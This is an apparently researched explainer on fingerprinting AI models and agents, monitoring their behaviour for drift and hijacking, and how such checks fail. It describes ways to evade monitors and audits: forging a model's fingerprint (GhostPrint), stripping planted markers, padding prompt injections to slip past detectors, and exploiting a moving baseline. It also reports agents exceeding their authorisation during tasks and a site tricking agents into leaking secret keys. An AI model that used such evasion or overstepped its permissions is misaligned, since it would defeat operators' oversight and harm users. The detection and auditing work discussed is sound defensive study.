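A provider that expects an audit can also prepare for it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that dishonest providers may recognise test questions, or mix answers from the real model and a substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also considers resellers that might choose the model based on how much a request looks like part of an audit. The operator of the shopping service would do better to hide its test questions among ordinary requests than to send them all at once.

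### Looking for a planted marker

A developer can make a model easier to identify later by training it to give fixed, unusual answers to a few secret questions. Suppose the developer uses ten questions and picks each answer at random from a list of 256 words. An unrelated model has at most a 1 in 256 chance of giving the right word to any one question, and about a 1 in 140,000 chance of getting three or more right. A service that gets eight right almost certainly runs that model or one built from it.

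The survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) presents fingerprinting as a way for developers to protect their ownership of language models. One technique it names, Chain & Hash, uses answers planted in the model. Another, ProFLingo, leaves the model unchanged and searches for questions that already get distinctive responses.

A watermark slightly changes the choice of words throughout a model's output. Watermarks work poorly for agents, because a small change can break the strict format that a tool requires. A planted marker doesn't change ordinary tool calls, but only someone who knows the secret questions can check for it. If the developer gave these questions to every shop, a dishonest provider would soon learn them too. The marker may also survive further training, so it can show where a model came from but not which version is running.

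### AgentTrace and the way an agent recovers from errors

All these methods need direct answers from the model, but an agent may respond mostly with tool calls. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) identify the model from the mistakes it makes in those calls and how it corrects them.

The auditor tells the agent to copy an awkward string, such as an ID number containing an invisible character, exactly into a tool's input. Different models can split the string into different tokens, and some then produce badly formed input. The tool rejects it, the harness passes the error message back, and the model tries again. In one example, two sizes of Llama 3 made the same first mistake because they split text the same way. The smaller one often cut the string short and got stuck in repeated errors, while the larger one more often rewrote the character in a form the tool accepted.

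AgentTrace estimates from practice runs how often each model makes each first error, and how often one type of repair follows another. The probability of a whole sequence under model M is

P(first outcome) × P(first repair, given that outcome) × P(second repair, given the first) × …

and the auditor picks the model with the highest average score over all the test strings, or probes.

Zhao and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3, two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B. They told every model except GPT-4o to claim to be GPT-4o. A random guess among the six would be right about 17 percent of the time.

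| Evidence | Accuracy with 50 probes |
|---|---|
| Writing style | 29.6% |
| Probability of the text under each model | 52.6% |
| First outcome only | 66.8% |
| Number of each type of repair, ignoring order | 77.0% |
| First outcome and repairs in order | 96.0% |

The full method reached 65.2 percent accuracy with one probe and 92.8 percent with ten. The order of repairs mattered most for models from the same family. The first outcome alone distinguished the two Llama models no better than chance, but adding the repairs raised accuracy to 93 percent.

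The writing-style method did badly largely because the deception worked, so it recognised GPT-4o but missed most of the impostors. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare AgentTrace with LLMmap, which they considered unsuited to tool calls. The 100 trials per model are also less varied than they might seem, because every 50-probe trial used the same 50 held-out strings. All six candidates are older models, and newer ones may make fewer of the formatting mistakes that help identify them. The test was also closed-set, meaning the correct answer was always one of the six candidates.

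The results also depend on the harness staying the same. Every model ran with the same tools, error messages and rules for retrying. This matches the situation of the shopping service's operator, which controls its own harness and wants to know whether a supplier has changed the model. A shop that offers agents an ordering tool could see their failed calls too, but it wouldn't know what each agent's harness had done to them. Some harnesses remove invisible characters or fix badly formed input before sending it, which could hide the first error. Others stop after one failure, which leaves no repairs by the model to study.

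## How behavioural baselines and drift detection work

Even if the operator of the shopping service knows exactly which model it rents, the agent may start placing twice as many orders as before. To notice this, the operator needs a record of how the agent normally acts, called a behavioural baseline. A lasting departure from the baseline is called drift. Drift can come from an attack, a software update or a change in what customers ask for.

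### Building the baseline

The operator first chooses what to record. The harness handles every tool call, so it can log which tools the agent calls and in what order, which data it touches, how long it waits between calls, what each session costs and how often the model refuses a request. A hijacked agent might touch data it has never needed. If a cheaper model is swapped in under the same name, the change might first show up in the timing or the refusals. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a security system at Uber that also records the user's request and the agent's reasoning. This context helps because a log of file writes alone can't show whether an agent was saving its settings or stealing a password.

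The operator then records the agent's behaviour over a reference period. This period should be long enough to include weekends and sales, and the operator should check it for attacks, because if the agent was already hijacked, the baseline would include the hijacked behaviour. A few sessions are not enough because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, an agent can respond differently to identical inputs, so the operator has to learn how much its behaviour varies when nothing is wrong.

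The baseline must also account for the task. Suppose 5 percent of the agent's calls are writes (orders and other changes) when customers compare shoes, and 30 percent when they reorder something. If reorders make up 20 percent of calls, writes make up 10 percent overall. If a sale raises the share of reorders to 60 percent, writes double to 20 percent, even though the agent handles each kind of request as before. A separate baseline for each kind of request avoids this false alarm, but leaves fewer sessions in each group. The operator should sort sessions by what the customer asked for, because if it sorted them by what the agent did, a hijacked session full of orders would look like a normal reorder.

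### Two ways to measure the same change

Suppose that, for one kind of request, the agent's calls were 60 percent searches, 30 percent reads and 10 percent writes during the reference period. In the latest 200 calls, the shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent.

Banks monitor their credit-scoring models with the population stability index (PSI), which adds up, over all categories,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

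The chi-squared test compares counts instead. For each category it computes

(observed calls − expected calls)² / expected calls.

| Tool | Old share | New share | Part of PSI | Expected calls | Observed calls | Part of chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 60% | 50% | 0.0182 | 120 | 100 | 3.3 |
| Read | 30% | 30% | 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Write | 10% | 20% | 0.0693 | 20 | 40 | 20.0 |
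| Total | | | 0.0875 | 200 | 200 | 23.3 |

Analysts usually treat a PSI below 0.1 as too small to worry about. The PSI here is about 0.09, so it raises no alarm, although writes have doubled. The chi-squared statistic of 23.3 gives a p-value of about 0.00001, far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The results differ because PSI measures only the size of a change, while chi-squared also depends on the amount of data. With 20 calls in the same proportions, PSI would still be 0.09, but chi-squared would be 2.3 and the p-value 0.31. Neither formula reflects that an unwanted order costs the customer more than an unwanted search. An operator concerned about orders should therefore also set a limit on writes alone.

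The tiny p-value is valid only if the calls are independent, and calls within a session aren't. A customer who buys shoes may add socks, so one write makes another more likely. Suppose the 200 calls came from ten sessions of 20 calls each, with a correlation of 0.2 between calls in the same session. A common rough correction divides chi-squared by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2, or 4.8. This reduces chi-squared to 4.9 and raises the p-value to about 0.09, which many analysts wouldn't count as evidence of a change. The operator could instead shuffle whole sessions between the two periods, much as the two-sample test for APIs shuffles answers.

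### Slow change and a moving baseline

A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small departures until they become noticeable. Each week it computes

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's share − baseline share − allowance).

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up in the total. For example, a detector might have a baseline of 10 percent writes, an allowance of 1 percentage point and an alarm level of 10 points. If writes rise by one point a week, from 11 percent in the first week to 15 percent in the fifth, the detector adds 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and raises the alarm in week five. PSI would then be only 0.02. With 200 independent calls a week, the share of writes varies by about 2 points by chance, so a much lower alarm level would produce frequent false alarms.

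A CUSUM works only if the baseline is fixed. If the operator replaced the baseline every week with the previous week's figures, the agent's writes could double over ten weeks without an alarm, because they would never differ from the baseline by more than a point. A patient attacker could use this to make the agent's new behaviour look normal.

The operator can prevent this by keeping the original baseline and comparing the agent with both the original and the recent one. It should replace the original only after someone has explained the change and accepted it. If the operator installs a new model, the old baseline no longer applies, and the agent needs a new reference period. Until that period ends, the operator could limit the agent's orders, for the same reason that Hsu and colleagues propose that a bank suspend a reliability profile when the model changes.

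### Drift in a simulation and in repeated runs

If an operator tracks twelve independent measures, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per check, the chance of at least one false alarm per check is 46 percent. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines twelve measures into a single stability index between 0 and 1. The measures include the similarity of answers over time, a chi-squared comparison of tool use, and how often a person has to step in. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index covers windows of 50 interactions and raises an alarm when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

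Rath reports that in 847 simulated workflows, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 87.3 percent for stable systems but 50.6 percent for drifting ones. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions about how agents deteriorate, so an operator can't use them to predict how soon a real agent will drift.

The shopping agent could change its use of tools completely without setting off the alarm, as long as everything else stayed perfect. The three measures of tool use together carry a quarter of the index's weight, so if all three fell to zero, the index would be exactly 0.75, and the alarm requires it to fall below 0.75. Twenty interactions are also a small baseline, since 20 calls weren't enough to distinguish a doubling of writes from chance in the example above.

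*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) compared three configurations of an agent over 6,000 runs. Two of them added features that bind names and trigger events, and their behaviour differed from the baseline by 5.3 and 5.1 percent on average. Behaviour changed a great deal on a few tasks and barely on most. Task success was 74.7 percent for the baseline and 74.4 and 74.6 percent for the others. The paper withdrew its significance test because the data for the individual runs didn't reproduce it, so the averages are descriptive only, but they illustrate that an agent's behaviour can change while its success rate stays almost the same.

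### Why most alarms can be false

Rare attacks cause the operator the same problem that rare impostors caused the shop. Suppose the shopping service handles 10,000 sessions a day and attackers have compromised 10 of them. Its detector catches 90 percent of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others.

True alarms: 10 × 0.90 = 9
False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only 9 of about 209 alarms, or 4 percent, are correct. If each takes five minutes to investigate, the day's alarms take more than 17 hours. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2 percent to 0.09 percent, or about one normal session in 1,110.

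A second, slower check can filter out false alarms. If it kept 90 percent of the true alarms and dismissed 95 percent of the false ones, about 8 true and 10 false alarms would remain. This only works if the two checks don't make the same mistakes.

False alarms affect users as well as taking up security analysts' time. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding unapproved agents on company computers, warns that if users have to acknowledge alarms, a tool that interrupts people who did nothing wrong can lose their trust within a day.

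Scoring every call creates even more chances for a false alarm. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports detection at a setting that flags 5 percent of normal calls. At that rate, a normal session of 51 calls, about the average in its test, could produce two or three false alarms. The test includes a sudden switch to another user's habits, a gradual move towards those habits, and one or two hijacked tasks in an otherwise normal session. The behavioural detector needs some history before it can score a session, so it starts at call 20 and covers 61 percent of calls. It can't catch a hijacked agent that orders gift cards on its fifth call, so a separate check of each call against the task has to cover the earlier calls.

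### Detecting hijacked sessions

Published tests of hijacking detectors contain a far higher share of attacks than an operator should expect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test sessions. None of the evaluations varied that share.

Some of these tests also use artificial anomalies. *TrajAD* (2026) makes its faulty sessions by altering correct ones. *TraceAegis* (2025) checks sessions against rules learned from normal behaviour. It outperforms several general language models, but on its own benchmark, in which about half the sessions are anomalous. False alarms can be very common even on artificial data. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector that was trained and tested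 with 35,000 synthetic records and flagged 66.7 percent of the benign ones.

Abbasi and colleagues tested several detectors, mainly on *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions that is unrelated to Rath's paper. They trained five detectors on it, plus variants of two of them, and also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that needs no training on the benchmark. AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions, and prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The table shows results for AlignmentCheck and four of the trained detectors, including their results on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models.

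| What the detector uses | AUROC on AgentDrift | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct alarms if 2% of sessions are attacked | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour, such as session length | 0.83 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 0.48 |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.88 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.47 |
| Behaviour and the order of tools | 0.94 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.51 |
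| Full text of the session | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | At least 77% | 0.52 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 0.93 |

The detector in the second row has a respectable AUROC, yet at a 2 percent attack rate it raises about 12 false alarms for every true one. On the shopping service, where one session in 1,000 is compromised, it would catch about 8 of the 10 compromised sessions and wrongly flag more than 1,900 normal ones. Its precision also depends on which kinds of normal sessions the test includes. It wrongly flagged 12 percent of ordinary sessions but 39 percent of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that resemble attacks.

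No detector trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The text detector seems to have learned how AgentDrift's data was generated. For instance, the string "2026" appeared in 74 percent of the benign training sessions but only 5 percent of the attacked ones. A text detector trained on AgentDojo instead reached 0.996 there, largely because five fixed attack phrases, which a real attacker can reword, appeared in nearly every compromised session and in no benign one.

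Unfamiliar tools also raised false alarms. The researchers simulated them by hiding tool names from the trained detectors. With every name hidden, the false alarm rate rose from 19 to 66 percent for the detector that counts tools, and from 4.5 to 74 percent for the one that follows their order. Randomly replacing some tool names with "unknown" during training kept the second detector's rate between 5 and 7 percent. An operator that gives its agent a new payment tool should therefore expect to recheck its detector's threshold.

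Attackers can also evade a detector by manipulating what it measures. The behavioural detectors relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned, and an attacker who plants a prompt injection controls part of that text. Adding 1,200 characters to an injection cut the share of attacks the second detector caught from 77 to 3 percent, and the third detector caught none. Abbasi and colleagues didn't test whether the longer injections would still fool an agent.

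AlignmentCheck could still rank sessions on both benchmarks, probably because it compares an action with the request rather than with past behaviour. Its AgentDojo score may overstate its ability, since Meta, its developer, had already evaluated it on that benchmark. At a 2 percent attack rate, most of its alarms would still be false, with about 10 percent correct on AgentDojo. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, 32 percent of alarms would be correct on AgentDojo, but only 5 percent on AgentDrift.

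All of these detectors scored complete sessions. They could help the operator find affected customers afterwards, but not stop a payment.

### A deployment at Uber

When Li and colleagues published their results, their system had been running at Uber for more than ten months and covered over 7,200 computers and 10,000 agent sessions a day. The base-rate arithmetic supports its two-stage design. A lightweight language-model check sends anything suspicious to a second model, which investigates and can read a tool's source code, look up known attacks and consult company policy. Neither stage compares the agent with a statistical baseline of its own past behaviour.

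In the deployment, the system found hundreds of cases in which passwords or keys had accidentally left the company network. Such leaks are probably more common than hijacked agents. These cases don't show what share of leaks and attacks the system catches, because nobody knows how many it missed.

Li and colleagues measured detection on a benchmark built from Uber's experience, with 42 malicious tasks and 260 benign ones. The system caught 67 percent of the attacks and raised no false alarms. However, a system with a false-alarm rate of about 1.1 percent could also raise none in 260 tasks, and that rate would mean more than 100 false alarms in 10,000 sessions.

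The software on employees' computers collects records once an hour, so evidence of an attack may take up to an hour to reach the detector. Uber added a separate filter that blocks leaked passwords and keys immediately, and 97.2 percent of its flags were correct. Many access keys have a recognisable format, which makes them easier to detect than a hijacked order, which can look like any other order.

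### Monitoring a model for silent updates

An agent's behaviour can change because the API provider has updated the underlying model. The operator can check for this by running the same small test on the API endpoint at regular intervals and comparing the answers with earlier ones, rather than with those of a trusted copy of the model.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends an API the letter "x" and requests a single token in reply. Some APIs also return the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which reveal small changes even when the chosen token stays the same. Because these probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, the method compares average log probabilities from the latest 24 hourly requests with those from the previous 24.

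Only 23 percent of the endpoints they reached through OpenRouter returned such probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same group, uses "border inputs". These are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token of the reply. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually gives the same first token every time, but on a border input it switches between the tied ones. Even a slight change to the model's weights can break the tie, and then only one of the tokens appears.

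Both groups tested their methods on models they had altered themselves, where they knew the right answer, and then on live services.

| | Log probabilities | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on altered models | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Yearly cost of hourly tests at GPT-4.1 prices | $0.14 | About $2.20 |
| Live endpoints | 189 | 53 |
| Monitoring period | More than four months | 23 days |
| Frequency | Hourly | Daily |
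| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Changes that a provider's public record confirms | None | 1 |

The one confirmed change was at Together AI, which recorded in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Nobody outside the providers knows whether the other alarms were right. In June and July 2025, while the log-probability monitoring was still running, the researchers asked some providers about the changes suspected so far. Two companies said they couldn't discuss them, and two didn't reply. The live results therefore give neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. To limit false alarms, the researchers set a strict threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, so they may have missed smaller changes.

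Detecting a change also takes time. With hourly requests, it takes a full day before all the answers in the newer window come from the new model. The border-input study counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Both methods could miss an intermittent fault. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks.

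Comparing neighbouring days might also miss a provider that changes its service in many small steps, because the baseline moves each day. Chauvin and colleagues mention CUSUM as an alternative but didn't test it.

### What a measured change means

In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from about 98 percent in March to about 2 percent in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tested numbers that weren't, they found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called almost none prime. The model's behaviour had changed a great deal, but the test gave no evidence that it had ever been good at the task. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* notes that the study compared openly different versions, so it had not detected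 a secret update.

Similarly, a drift alarm shows an operator that a number has changed, but the operator still has to find out why.

| Possible cause | Check | If confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Repeat fixed test questions through the API | Retest the agent and build a new baseline |
| New prompt or harness | Run saved tasks on the old and new versions | Keep the update or undo it |
| New tasks | Compare sessions with the same kind of request | Adjust the baseline for the mix of requests |
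| Hijacking | Look for actions that follow a web page's instructions instead of the customer's | Stop the session and cancel its orders |
| Slow change hidden by a moving baseline | Compare with the original baseline | Investigate before accepting the new behaviour |

Several possible causes can be present at once, so finding one doesn't show that it changed the agent's behaviour. *You've Changed* (2025) presents a method for detecting changes in a model from its text, but acknowledges that the method can't determine why an application behaves differently. If an agent places extra orders on Tuesday after a model update on Monday, the update isn't necessarily the cause. The operator could rerun some of Tuesday's requests on the old model, if the provider still offers it.

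An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 sessions in which agents had done so. Three language models judged the first violation in each session, and by majority vote they found that 85.4 percent of these violations helped with the assigned task and showed no sign of an error. The shopping agent might, for example, open a customer's saved addresses without permission because it needs one for the order. The judges agreed very little on the reason behind a failure, scoring 0.085 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. This gives the operator little reason to expect a language model to sort its alarms reliably by cause.

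Sometimes recorded behaviour is not enough to tell two cases apart. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes "behavioural twins", an AI agent and an ordinary program that run the same script with the same pattern of connections. A rule based on behaviour alone has to flag both or neither. The two differ only in the remote service they contact, which for the agent is a language model. *ProvAgent* (2026), which monitors ordinary computer processes, likewise found that most of its false alarms came from processes that behaved alike. An order for forty gift cards poses the same problem, because it looks identical whether the instruction came from the customer or from a web page. To find out which, the operator would have to check the customer's request or ask the customer.

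## Why a fingerprint is weak proof of identity

When a shop recognises an agent by its typing, or an operator recognises a model by its answers, the match is much weaker evidence of identity than a valid signature. Other software can show the same pattern, either by coincidence or because someone copied it.

### Secrets and observable traits

A signature depends on a private key that the shop never sees, but every website an agent visits can record its habits, such as its headers, its scrolling and the gaps between its keystrokes. Anyone who can measure a habit well enough to recognise it has much of what they need to imitate it.

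| | Signature | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | A private key | Timing, connection details, wording and other visible traits |
| Who can produce it | Anyone who holds the key | Anyone who runs the same software or imitates it well enough |
| Tied to one order | Yes, if it covers the order and a one-time value | No |
| Remedy if someone copies it | Replace the key | Change how the agent behaves |
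| After a software update | Still valid | May no longer match |

Two models can also have similar fingerprints when neither was copied from the other. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) identifies models by how their internal calculations respond to small disturbances. Gemma-2B and a small Llama model gave very similar results, although different companies had trained them on different data. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared 165 models by their single-token answers. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3 percent of true claims about a model's identity and accepted 7.3 percent of false ones. That rate of false acceptance would be far too high for a signature scheme.

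Kang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with browsing agents. Their system would treat two agents as one if both used the same software and made decisions in the same way.

### One product with a million users

Suppose someone logs in to a customer's bank account and asks to transfer 2,000 pounds. The bank is 99 percent sure that the session comes from a particular browsing agent, a product with a million users. If the bank knew nothing else and every user was equally likely to be behind the session, the chance that it was any one of them would be

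0.99 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. A perfect classifier wouldn't help, since the chance would still be one in a million. Picking out one person from a million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, and knowing the product provides none of them.

The bank does know more, because the session used the customer's password. It wants to know whether the user is the customer or a thief, and the fingerprint changes the odds as follows:

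new odds of a thief = old odds × (share of thieves' sessions that use this product / share of customers' sessions that use it).

Suppose the chance of a thief, based on other checks, is 1 in 1,000. If thieves and customers use the product identified by the fingerprint equally often, the fingerprint doesn't change that chance. If the product appears in 20 percent of thieves' sessions but only 2 percent of customers', it is 10 times as common among thieves, and the chance rises to about 1 in 100. That justifies a closer look, but about 99 of every 100 such sessions would still belong to the real customer. If this customer uses the product every day, a match is mildly reassuring, though a thief who knows that can subscribe to the same product.

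Even if the bank knew the agent belonged to the customer, it wouldn't know whether the customer had consented to the transfer. The agent types and clicks the same way whether it is following the customer's request or hidden instructions on a web page. Thousands of instances share those habits, so the fingerprint doesn't show which one is acting. It can at best indicate the kind of software, and it may not do even that when a familiar model runs in an unfamiliar harness.

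Agents also make browsing habits less useful to banks for identifying customers. A study of 150,000 people by Crichton and others, cited by Kang and colleagues, found that these habits are highly distinctive and change slowly. Combining habits with browser details identified people among 100,000 users with an F1 score of 0.869. But when an agent does the browsing, many of the habits the bank sees are the agent's, and a million customers may share them.

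### Forging a model's fingerprint

An API provider that secretly supplies a weaker model could also train that model to pass the shopping service's tests. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tried this with an attack called GhostPrint in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. They gave a weak model a little extra training so that it would answer an auditor's questions like the stronger model. The attacker knew the auditing method and the type of question, but not the exact questions.

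The experiment used three pairs of models: Gemma 1.1 with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion, and Phi-3 with 3.8 and 14 billion. The table shows how often the weak model passed as the strong one before and after the extra training, with the real strong model's pass rate in brackets.

| Test | Gemma 1.1 | Qwen2 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 12% → 95% (92%) | 4% → 76% (81%) | 6% → 80% (91%) |
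| A classifier trained on ordinary chat answers | 7% → 59% (99%) | 7% → 71% (99%) | 29% → 64% (77%) |
| Gao and colleagues' two-sample test | 7% → 23% (100%) | 33% → 40% (97%) | 43% → 60% (97%) |

LLMmap did badly, passing the imitation of Gemma more often than the real model. The two-sample test did better. Its percentages appear to come from about 30 trials each, so the increase for Qwen2 may be only two trials. An imitation trained to fool all three tests at once still passed LLMmap 77 to 86 percent of the time, so adding more tests doesn't necessarily stop the attack.

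Imitating a model from another family was much harder with LLMmap, where the attack succeeded 0 and 6 percent of the time in two trials, but the chat classifier accepted 95 and 97 percent of these imitations. The weak models also remained weak after the extra training. The false Gemma scored 38 percent on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, while the model it was imitating scored 59 percent. An operator who measured answer quality might therefore notice a fraud that the fingerprint missed. All the models were small and fairly old, and Zhang and colleagues name larger ones as the next step.

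Their theory explains why a weak model can pass at all. It can't match a stronger model on every question, but it only has to match it on the auditor's questions. For a single layer of the model, they prove that the best achievable average error is at most

‖R‖² × (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …).

R is the difference between the two models' weights, and r limits how much the attacker can adjust the weak model. Each λ measures how much the questions vary in one direction, and the λs are ordered from most variation to least. If the questions vary in only r directions, the remaining terms are zero and the imitation can be perfect. This is a reason to use varied questions, but they may still not expose an impostor, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error. The formula also doesn't describe a complete language model.

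Nobody has measured forgery of browsing fingerprints in the same way. Kang and colleagues expect that an agent's or a person's connection details would be the hardest to imitate, and that copying only some of the traits would leave inconsistencies. That fits Fayolle and colleagues' finding that attempts to hide an agent often made it easier to detect, but Kang and colleagues didn't test their system against such attempts.

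### Removing a planted marker

The secret questions that a developer plants in a model are harder to forge because they depend on a secret. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Chain & Hash links the questions and answers cryptographically, which makes it impractical to create a conflicting set. But the company hosting the model can still suppress the answers.

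Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten schemes that developers could use to prove that someone is running their model. The host had the model's weights and knew how each scheme worked, but didn't know the secret questions and had no other model of the same quality to use. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of about 1 and 8 billion parameters, each with 16 or 128 fingerprints. They counted how many secret questions no longer produced a recognisable answer, and used four benchmarks to check that the model remained useful.

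Eight schemes, including Chain & Hash and ProFLingo, failed on every question. A ninth failed on 94 percent and the tenth, which uses a watermark, on 65 percent. The paper's abstract overstates these last two results by claiming that the attacks bypassed all ten schemes "completely". At a failure rate of 94 percent, about 8 of 128 fingerprint answers would survive the attack, which could be enough for the owner to identify the model if unrelated models almost never gave those answers.

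Some of the weaknesses are hard to fix. For example, a model is often unusually certain of a planted answer, which helps a host detect it. A developer could plant the answer less firmly, but ordinary further training might then erase it. The absence of the planted answer is therefore weak evidence that the model belongs to someone else.

### False claims of ownership

*FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest developer could also use a fingerprint to accuse an innocent competitor of copying. The developer first registers a model and its fingerprint with a trusted third party, which records the date. The fingerprint consists of the model's responses to test inputs, which the developer has chosen so that unrelated models will respond in nearly the same way. When a competitor later releases an independent model, the third party finds that its responses match the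 earlier fingerprint and wrongly concludes that the competitor copied the registered model.

Shao and colleagues tried this attack on image classifiers. With a fingerprinting method called ModelDiff, it cut the distance between unrelated models from 0.131 to 0.093 on pictures of dogs, which is below the average of 0.108 for real copies. With another method, Zest, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the 0.095 for real copies. A third method could hardly recognise copies even before the attack.

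Similar attacks work on language models. *SELF* (2025) reports that a specially designed input raised the measured similarity of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 percent without changing either one.

FIT-Print defends against false claims by choosing a target signature in advance and requiring the model's responses to match it, which leaves much less room for accidental matches. It stopped every false claim in the researchers' tests. Anyone who has a model's weights can extract its natural fingerprint and claim to be the owner, so *iSeal* (2025) has the original developer build in a secret during training. *SPRINT* (2025) likewise adds a secret to the fingerprints that link a generated image to the model that made it.

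Some accusations against companies already rest on fingerprints. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) alleges that Huawei derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen-2.5 14B, because statistics of the two models' weights had an average correlation of 0.927. *One Token Is Enough* found that the answers of Palmyra X5, which its vendor markets as an in-house model, matched those of a Qwen model as closely as two samples from the same model usually match each other. That Qwen model's weights are public, so a match wouldn't show that anyone used them without permission. Both results warrant an explanation from the companies, but neither shows how the similarity arose.

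### When an honest agent changes

A fingerprint describes the software as it was when someone recorded it. Suppose the shopping service releases an update that changes the gap between keystrokes from 10 to 30 milliseconds. A bank that still relies on the old fingerprint may then reject real customers and accept a fraudster who copied the old pattern.

The bank would have to notice the update and record enough new sessions before it could retrain its classifier. If the service released the update gradually, both patterns would be genuine for a while. The bank could accept a wider range of behaviour to avoid turning customers away, but that would also let in less accurate imitations.

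Nobody knows how long a typical fingerprint lasts. Apart from ChatGPT Agent, most of the commercial agents that Wang and colleagues tested changed little during the study. Modifying a model can also disrupt its fingerprint. *One Token Is Enough* found that an Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 gave answers closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model in the comparison. Nvidia's heavy additional training had apparently obscured the model's origin.

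### The risk of being recognisable

A website that recognises an agent can show it a different page from the one people see. Zychlinski (2025) tested this in *A Whole New World* with a small internal website of technical documentation. People saw the ordinary page, but when the server detected an agent, it asked the agent to prove its identity with a secret key stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded against the coding agent Cursor whether it used Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

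The test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. It used one agent and one website, and the paper doesn't report the number of runs per model. Newer models may also be less likely to comply with a request for a secret key.

The attack is hard to notice because a customer who opens the same address sees a harmless page, and a security scanner may see one too. The agent might still finish its original task after giving away the key.

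Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their browser details to blend in with human visitors. This would make them harder for a malicious site to single out, but also harder for an honest shop to recognise. Other defences avoid this conflict. A security company could visit websites with a scanner that looks like an agent and compare the pages it receives with the ones people see. An operator could also split its agent in two, so that the part that reads web pages has few permissions and passes only structured data to the part that makes decisions.

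Signing requests also makes an agent recognisable, and more reliably than fingerprinting does. But the operator can choose which sites receive a signature, while any site the agent visits can try to fingerprint it.

### What fingerprints are still good for

The best argument for fingerprints is that they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Web Bot Auth is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues list Atlas, Browser Use, Comet and Skyvern as agents that didn't use it at the time of their study. A fraudster has good reason not to sign requests. Without fingerprints, a shop would have little evidence for identifying such visitors.

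Fingerprints can also expose a false declaration. If a visitor's User-Agent names an ordinary browser but its encrypted connection looks like that of a simple script, at least one of the two is misleading. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Li and others that uncovered bots on a large scale this way. Kang and colleagues also found inconsistencies in their own data. For example, AutoGen gave conflicting information about its browser.

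A mismatched fingerprint can be a useful warning even when the signature is valid. If an order carries the shopping service's signature but the agent behaves like a different product, a thief may have stolen the key, or the service may have released an update. The shop can't tell which from the fingerprint, but it has a good reason to ask. To avoid suspicion, a thief would have to imitate the agent as well as steal the key. A fingerprint can therefore add some protection to a credential, but it can't replace one.

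How the shop or bank should respond depends on what happens if the fingerprint is wrong.

| Decision | Is a fingerprint enough? | Consequence of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a credential or the customer's confirmation | Yes | An honest customer loses a little time |
| Limit the rate of requests | Yes | An honest agent works more slowly for a while |
| Release money | No | A thief may get money that the bank can't recover |
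| Assign blame | No | An innocent customer or company may face a ban or a legal claim |

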